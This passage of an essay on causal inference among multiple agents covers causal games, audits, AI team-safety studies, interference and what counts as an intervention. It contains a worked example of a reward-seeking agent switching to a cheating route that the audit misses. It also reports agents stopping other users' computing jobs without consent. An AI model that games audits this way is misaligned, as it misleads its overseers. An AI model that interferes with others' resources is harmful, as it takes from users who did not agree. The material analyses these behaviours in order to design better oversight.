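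The added arrows can form a cycle, which ordinary causal graphs cannot contain. The firm's best policy depends on what workers do, and the workers' best policy depends on whom the firm hires. Such a game can have several equilibria, so a causal question may have several answers. For example, if someone sent all workers to university without the firm's knowledge, the workers' average payoff could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, depending on the equilibrium they started from. Analysts can report the whole range or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium.

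Some agents may know about an intervention while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory to these cases. It proves that any intervention can be built from four basic ones: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. Each agent chooses its policy after the steps it can see.

They use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show that a reward can worsen the outcome when only some agents know about it. Alice and Bob each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 5. Normally both defect, for a total of −4. Suppose a designer removes the loss for mutual cooperation but tells only Alice. Cooperating and defecting are now both equilibrium choices for her, and if she picks between them at random while Bob still defects, the total averages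 −4.5. This result depends on Alice sometimes cooperating, but defecting is never worse for her, so a cautious Alice would always defect.

### An audit with a way around it

A similar calculation shows how wrong a prediction about an audit can be. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per task for honest work and 3 for cheating by route A. The company introduces an audit that catches half of the cheating by route A, and the agent gets −3 when caught. The average reward for cheating by A is then ½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0, which is less than the reward for honest work. There may also be a route B, which has a reward of 2.9 and is not covered by the audit.

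| | The agent's choice | Tasks with detected cheating | Tasks with undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | A | 0% | 100% |
| Audit, policy fixed | A | 50% | 50% |
| Audit, agent re-optimises, only A exists | Honest work | 0% | 0% |
| Audit, agent re-optimises, B exists | B | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary do-query gives the second row. This prediction is too pessimistic if A is the only way to cheat and too optimistic if B exists. The company can't tell from the audit's records which of the last two rows applies, because the audit finds no cheating in either case.

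A weaker audit would have the same problem. If it catches a share p of the cheating by route A, that route is worth 3 − 6p to the agent. The agent prefers B to A once p exceeds 1/60, so an audit that catches only 2% of the cheating by A is enough to make it switch to B. It doesn't prefer honest work to A until p exceeds 1/3. To make honest work the best choice, the company has to catch just over a third of the cheating on each route.

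The company also has to decide whether to announce the audit. If A is the only route, announcing the audit stops the cheating, while a secret audit catches half of it. If B exists, the secret audit is better, at least until the agent learns from penalties to avoid A. A causal influence diagram can show this risk in advance because it contains the path route → detection → payoff, which means the agent can gain by influencing whether the audit detects it. The company should therefore look for other routes before relying on the audit.

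### Assigning responsibility in a team of agents

Teams of language-model agents also adapt, but in a less calculating way. An agent that behaves safely alone may behave differently when others share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model, for five Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, and treating even 27 would bring the average cost to $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

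The standard team had a manager who divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 points with the two weaker models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview (3 points) and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

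The researchers then changed how the teams were organised:

- They added a group chat for all the agents.
- They had reviewers approve each piece of work, either for quality or specifically for safety. The reviewers were separate agents, the other programmers or the manager.
- They made every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, or told programmers to report concerns to the manager.
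- They had the manager name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file.
- They had the manager write a safety specification and share it with the team before dividing up the work.
- They combined the safety lead with the specification.

Combining the safety lead with the specification was the only reliable intervention. It brought the sepsis teams up to the level of single agents with every model, and it worked for the recommender with every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap. The safety lead alone had uneven results, and the specification alone helped modestly. Group chat helped two of the more capable models on the sepsis task, but neither chat nor review worked consistently.

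These are average gains in safety score over the standard team, across the five models:

| | Sepsis | Share of gain linked to testing, discovery and repair | Recommender | Share of gain linked to testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 74% | 4.3 points | 13% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% | 1.5 points | Gain too small to tell |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% | 5.3 points | 1% |
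| Lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% | 8.5 points | 23% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% | 12.4 points | 16% |

The shares come from a test of why teams do worse. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered harmful results, and whether any tried to fix them. They estimated each gain twice, once without controlling for these three behaviours (M₀) and once controlling for them (M₃). The share is (M₀ − M₃) / M₀, which for the single agent on the sepsis task is (0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 = 84%.

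Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the forms of organisation at random, so the gains are causal. They only observed the three behaviours, so, as they acknowledge, the shares are not causal. A team that takes safety more seriously may both test its program more and make it more cautious, even if the testing changes nothing. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result when it labelled the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but the result could still have influenced which quotations it looked for. A stronger test would run the complete program automatically in a random half of the team runs and show the agents the results.

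On the recommender task, the three behaviours account for little of the gap, so diffusion of responsibility explains at most part of it. On both tasks, the specification seems to work differently. It hardly changed how often agents tested the sepsis program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

The team study also included ten consulting assignments, some ethically dubious. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical score of the team's proposals above a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. But the scores cover only runs that produced a proposal. In one condition that stressed business goals, that rule excluded 124 of Sonnet 4.6's 150 single-agent runs. If many of these were refusals, the comparison leaves out some of the single agent's safest behaviour.

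### Agents that share a resource

In the teams above, all agents worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and had the agents share a computing budget, a queue for code changes, a clinic's calendar or a group order. In all four settings, these teams did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone. In the computing budget setting with Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for one that could not.

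The same change could help in one setting and do harm in another. Messages made the Opus 5 team more effective with the computing budget, but lowered its success rate from 81.0% to 69.5% in the clinic, where agents could already see one another's notes on patients. Adding a team lead improved results with the computing budget at every team size. For group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which a team had ignored a user's request, this time allowing only a lead to check out. The team honoured the request in 47.4% of these reruns, only slightly more than the 45.5% when the episodes were rerun without any change. Even the unchanged reruns often succeeded because the researchers had selected failures, many of which were due to bad luck.

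A more specific remedy worked better. Agents had often placed the order before reading a message that contained the request, so the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73.1% of the failed episodes succeeded on the rerun.

Some agents also gained at other users' expense. With the GPT and Qwen models, agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes where this happened usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario. This association doesn't show that the interference raised the scores, but a group score can be high while individual users lose out.

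### Interference

Stopping another user's job is an example of interference, where what happens to one agent changes the outcome for another. Interference undermines the usual reading of a randomised trial. Suppose ten agents compete for five slots on a machine, and each gets a slot half the time. A developer tells five randomly chosen agents to submit their jobs early. They take all the slots, so the success rate in the trial is 100% with the instruction and 0% without it. If all ten agents get the instruction, five still miss out, so the success rate stays at 50%, the same as if none had received it.

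P(Y | do(X = 1)) is ambiguous here because an agent's outcome depends on what the other agents were told. With n agents, the outcome of agent i is a function Yᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) of all n settings. Applying a single-agent graph to each agent separately leaves out the arrows between agents. The lottery for reviewing an agent's runs avoided this problem because reviewing one run did not affect the others.

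One solution is to randomise whole groups. Srinivasan and colleagues assigned each form of organisation to an entire team, so the measured result includes the agents' effects on one another. This works as long as the teams don't affect each other, for example by competing for the same machines.

Tests of individual agents can miss interference. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent could send a request to service A, send one to service B, or wait. A group completed all eight jobs if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups all the agents received the same number as input, and in others each received its own. In two of the models tested, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether the input was shared or separate, yet the group results differed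 markedly. Agents that react to the same input tend to make the same choice, so they overload one service and leave the other idle.

Copies of one model are especially prone to this. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a driving experiment in which a shared warning about other drivers led AI agents to keep avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

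### Feedback over time

Feedback creates a different difficulty, because it produces a cycle in a causal graph that has one node per variable. For example, the posts a recommender shows change what users want, users' clicks become training data, and the retrained recommender chooses the next posts. The usual solution is to give each variable a separate node for each time step, so that today's posts affect tomorrow's tastes and no arrow points back in time. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) uses a graph of this kind, indexed by user and time.

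The graph then has no cycles, but "the effect of the intervention" can now mean several things. Changing today's posts is a different intervention from changing the posts every day, and either may have one effect after a week and another after a year. Separate time steps also don't help when agents choose their policies simultaneously, each anticipating the others. In that case, the analyst needs either a model of how the agents learn or the set of equilibria that Hammond and colleagues use.

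In the audit example, the measured effect can depend heavily on when it is measured. Suppose route B exists and the company retrains its agent every week, and each retraining moves half of the remaining cheating by A to B. Undetected cheating falls from 100% of tasks to 50% when the audit begins, then rises to 75% after one retraining, 87.5% after two and about 94% after three. A trial that ended in the first week would correctly show that the audit halved undetected cheating, but the company would be wrong to rely on that result a month later.

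## Which real actions count as setting a variable

The operation do(X = x) changes an equation in a model, whereas an audit or a steering vector changes something in the world. Testing a causal model therefore requires deciding which real actions count as setting X to x. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue between two scientists to show how this decision can make a test worthless.

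Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. They have no common cause, so either A causes B or B causes A, and the data fit both models equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will vary exactly as before. Omar tries three times:

1. A now averages 2, while B averages 0 and still varies. Sofia replies that he hasn't set B to 5.
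2. B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well.
3. B is always 5 and A varies as before. Sofia says that this confirms her model.

Sofia accepts an action as the intervention she asked for only when the result matches her prediction. Someone who believed B causes A could do the same. Their model predicts that A will average 2.5 when B is set to 5, so they could dismiss the third result by saying Omar had also intervened on A.

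If Sofia answers that she only requires Omar to leave the distribution of A alone, her prediction becomes that A will keep its old distribution when Omar sets B to 5 without changing that distribution. This is true whichever variable causes the other.

### Why the obvious rule is circular

Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things that are easy to run together:

- the actions people can take and the data that result
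- a representation, meaning the variables that researchers calculate from the raw data
- a causal model of those variables
- an interpretation, which is a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions

A model passes its tests if it predicts the right distribution for every action that counts as an intervention under the rule. When a prediction fails, either the model or the rule may be wrong.

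The obvious rule copies the model's definition of an intervention. An action counts as do(B = 5) if it sets B to 5, leaves every other variable's dependence on its parents unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the graph excludes. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an action meets these conditions exactly when its result matches the model's prediction, so under this rule no experiment can contradict a model that fits the observations. Experiments then cannot determine what interventions would do, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, records alone cannot determine it either.

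It is hard to find a better rule, because four reasonable requirements together lead back to the circular one:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
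- An action that creates dependencies excluded by the graph doesn't count as an intervention.

Suppose an action counts as intervention d. Its result fits the graph by the fourth requirement, so the model contains some intervention b, perhaps one that changes every variable's equation, that reproduces the result exactly. If we add b to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by the first requirement and still counts as d by the third. The second requirement then implies that d and b predict the same result, so the action can count as d only if d predicted what happened.

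### Two ways out

One solution is to drop the first requirement and recognise only hard interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents. A variable that still depends on its parents then counts as untouched. Another is to drop the second requirement and count an action as an intervention on any variable it changes in the specified way, regardless of what else it changes. Omar's second attempt then counts as setting B to 5, as setting A to 1 and as doing both.

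The definitions give these verdicts on Omar's three attempts:

| Result | Circular rule | Hard interventions only | Any action that sets the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A averages 2, B averages 0 | Refutes neither model | Refutes both | Refutes both |
| A is 1, B is 5 | Refutes neither | Refutes neither | Refutes both |
| A as before, B is 5 | Refutes neither | Refutes neither | Refutes "B causes A" |

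Under either alternative, experiments can refute a model, but they can also refute a correct one. The first result refutes both models, even though one of them must be right. The last rule is stricter because any action that changes two variables at once can count against a correct model. It is also the only rule under which Sofia's experiment works as she intended.

If only hard interventions count, a supporter of "B causes A" can still explain the third result by saying that Omar cut A off from B. Omar would have to change A instead. Suppose he raises A's average to 3 and B's average also rises to 3. Because A still varies with B, the supporter has to treat this as an intervention on B alone, and their model then predicts that A's average will be 1.5 rather than 3.

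Jørgensen and colleagues also consider a rule that counts only the simplest action that produces the intended change. Suppose researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and the participants take up exercise to protect their health. The rule excludes this study as a test of smoking, because smoking without the exercise would be simpler. But researchers have to choose a measure of simplicity without relying on the causal model under test.

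### Setting total cholesterol

Even when everyone agrees that an action set the right variable, the variable may be one that people can set in several ways with different effects. In 2004, Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, called a manipulation ambiguous if the chosen value leaves the values of underlying causes open. In their example, total cholesterol is made up of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. The numbers are invented:

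| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

In the whole population, 48% of people have heart disease. Among those observed to have medium total cholesterol, 61% do. Setting everyone's total to medium could lower the population rate to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it was done.

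A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. Researchers who tested a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL would correctly find a rate of 10%, but they could not tell from their data that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol and a rate of 80%. They would have measured the effect of the drug, but they might report it as the effect of total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting the whole range, assigning probabilities to the different ways of reaching the target, or saying that the answer is unknown.

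Ambiguity about how a variable is set is sometimes harmless. In their second example, the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, and every way of reaching a medium total gives a risk of 30%. But HDL also affects another disease, whose risk is 20% with low HDL and 90% with high HDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has a single effect on heart disease, but its effect on the other disease depends on the HDL level.

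Jørgensen and colleagues use a version of this example to show how the circular rule can hide ambiguity. In their version, heart disease is a score with mean 2 × LDL − HDL. A model that contains only total cholesterol fits the observations and predicts that the score rises by half a point for each extra point of total cholesterol. But a diet that adds one point of LDL alone raises the score by two points. Under the circular rule, the model's defender can say that this diet must also have acted on heart disease directly. Only diets that raise LDL and HDL equally would then count as interventions on total cholesterol, and the model predicts their effect correctly (2 × ½ − ½ = ½).

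### Whether a causal claim needs a named intervention

Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute about obesity. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies of obesity and mortality for not specifying which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they were comparing. Different ways of changing a person's BMI may affect mortality differently, even if they lead to the same BMI. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes this view as a rule for choosing variables, under which X is suitable for studying effects on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y.

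Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention that changes only obesity and whatever responds to it. On this reading, it doesn't matter how obesity came about. The effects of diet and exercise are separate quantities, which the same causal model can represent if it includes those variables. Pearl compares obesity to tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas, but we can still talk about how pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.

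Pearl also explains why the effect of an impossible intervention is worth knowing. If a feasible intervention I, such as a new diet, affects Y only through X, and X and Y have no common cause, then

E[Y | do(I)] = Σ_x P(x | do(I)) E[Y | do(x)]

where E stands for the average. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, uses this formula to transfer knowledge between studies. Researchers can measure how the new diet changes X and combine this with an existing estimate of the effect of X. If X has no effect on Y, they can reject any intervention that works only through X without testing it.

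The formula fails if the intervention also affects Y in ways that don't go through X. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (Etievant and Viallon, 2019) shows that do(X = x) then captures only part of the intervention's effect. In simple linear models, that part is the indirect effect through X.

Claims about do(x) can be tested even when nobody can set X directly. In Pearl's example, a front-door graph, researchers can randomise the first variable but not the mediator. The second filter company could use this test. The front-door formula implied that requests raise harm, but randomising requests would show that they lower it, which would refute the assumptions behind the formula.

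*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that the critics' demand for well-defined interventions would stop epidemiologists from treating states such as obesity and high blood pressure as causes, and leave them only interventions to study. In *Authors’ Reply*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined.

Pearl's defence works well for a variable that people can't set directly but that other things respond to. A tyre's pressure, for example, affects the ride the same way however it arose. Total cholesterol in the first example is different, because heart disease responds to HDL and LDL separately and nothing responds to their sum. Changing the total means changing at least one of them, and the word "minimal" doesn't determine which. Pearl partly accepts this. He calls BMI a coarse proxy and says that a list of many factors would describe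 obesity better, and the 2019 paper leaves ambiguous treatments to separate work. The critics are right about summary measures whose components have different effects, but this doesn't justify rejecting every cause that nobody can manipulate.

### Making a language model more honest

Honesty in a language model is more like total cholesterol than tyre pressure. Jørgensen and colleagues mention several training methods that developers might use to increase honesty, and point out that people have no shared intuition about whether these are all the same intervention. Developers could also use a prompt or a steering vector.

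Suppose a benchmark asks a model 100 questions that tempt it to lie, and its honesty score is the share of questions on which it doesn't lie. In this invented example, a developer reaches the same score in three ways:

| | True answers | Refusals to answer | Lies | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% |
| Prompt asking for honesty | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% |
| Steering vector | 50 | 40 | 10 | 90% |
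| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 75 | 15 | 10 | 90% |

All three methods set honesty to 90%, but the number of true answers rises by 25 with the prompt, rises by 15 with fine-tuning, and falls by 10 with steering. So the effect of do(honesty = 90%) on how often users learn the truth depends on which method is used.

The methods could still differ even if all three rows were identical. A later instruction may override a prompt. Steering can push activations outside their normal range, or directly change both honesty and refusal. Fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses for every task, so it may change behaviour unrelated to the benchmark.

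The safest claim is about the specific action taken, such as adding a particular vector at a particular strength. A claim about honesty itself needs evidence that different ways of reaching the same honesty score have the same effect on the outcome. Developers can get this evidence by comparing several methods.

They also need to decide in advance how to check that an intervention changed honesty, using something other than the outcome they want to predict. Otherwise they can repeat Sofia's mistake. If steering towards honesty makes an agent less deceptive, they count that as a success, and if it doesn't, they conclude that the vector missed honesty. Jørgensen and colleagues expect such disputes to become more pressing as language models propose experiments, people carry them out, and the models judge the results, because people and models may not share conventions about what counts as changing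 only one variable.

### Intervening as a kind of conditioning

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that an intervention is itself a form of conditioning. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, locates the difference between the two in the evidence. Someone who learns that X = x is true should condition on that. Someone who learns that X = x *has been made true* knows more, and should condition on everything they know. What they know in addition is that the outside variables still have whatever values they had before. With u for those values, the two calculations are

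P(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) P(u)

Both average the same conditional probabilities, but the second keeps the original weights. The same difference in weights produced the gap between 8.0% and 3.7% in the example of the reviewed agent runs.

Huber concludes that causal inference is possible without a causal model, as long as we know which variables are the outside ones. This is of limited use in the review example, because the outside numbers determine whether staff review a run. For the 69% of runs that they didn't review, "reviewed, with these outside numbers" has a probability of zero, so P(y | x, u) is undefined. Huber acknowledges the problem and notes that one can always consult the causal model. But these are the runs that a rule of reviewing everything would affect, so predicting the rule's effect requires the model. Huber also gives a version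 that uses the parents of X instead of all outside variables, which requires knowing what the parents are. Huber's companion paper, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, shows that without any causal assumptions the distinction between being true and being made true disappears.

Richardson, Peters and Halpern (2025), in *Qualitative Mechanism Independence*, prove a related theorem in which the condition is on the noise that drives a variable. In the review example, that noise is U_X, and staff review a risky run if it is below 0.8 and a routine run if it is below 0.1. When U_X is below 0.1, they therefore review the run whatever its risk. Because U_X is independent of risk, 30% of these runs are risky, and

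P(Y = 1 | U_X < 0.1) = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

which equals P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Conditioning on review itself gives 8.0%, because it also brings in runs with U_X between 0.1 and 0.8, all of which are risky. In the same way, U_X of at least 0.8 means no review at any level of risk, and conditioning on that gives the 7.4% for do(X = 0).

The theorem generalises this calculation to any model without cycles whose noise variables are independent. In such a model, setting X to x has the same effect as conditioning on the event that the noise would produce X = x whatever the values of X's parents. This event must have a positive probability. If staff reviewed every risky run and no others, no value of the noise would lead to a review both when a run is risky and when it isn't, so the theorem would apply only to a slightly altered model.

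Richardson and colleagues stress that conditioning on the noise differs fundamentally from conditioning on X. The company's records show whether staff reviewed a run but not the value of U_X, so an analyst can't tell a risky run with U_X = 0.05 from one with U_X = 0.5. The review lottery solved this problem by revealing part of the noise. Without such a record, the analyst still needs a causal graph or an experiment to get from 8.0% to 3.7%, even if we call the intervention a kind of conditioning.

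An agent may have the missing information about its own actions. In the prize-or-frog game, the model picks box 1 by what is effectively a coin toss. If it conditions on both the toss and the choice, the probability of a prize correctly stays at one half. Huber makes a similar point about decision theory. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what the act is evidence for, while causal decision theory judges it by its effects. According to Huber, at least one version of the causal theory is a special case of the evidential theory, in which the agent's evidence includes the fact that the agent itself brought about the act.
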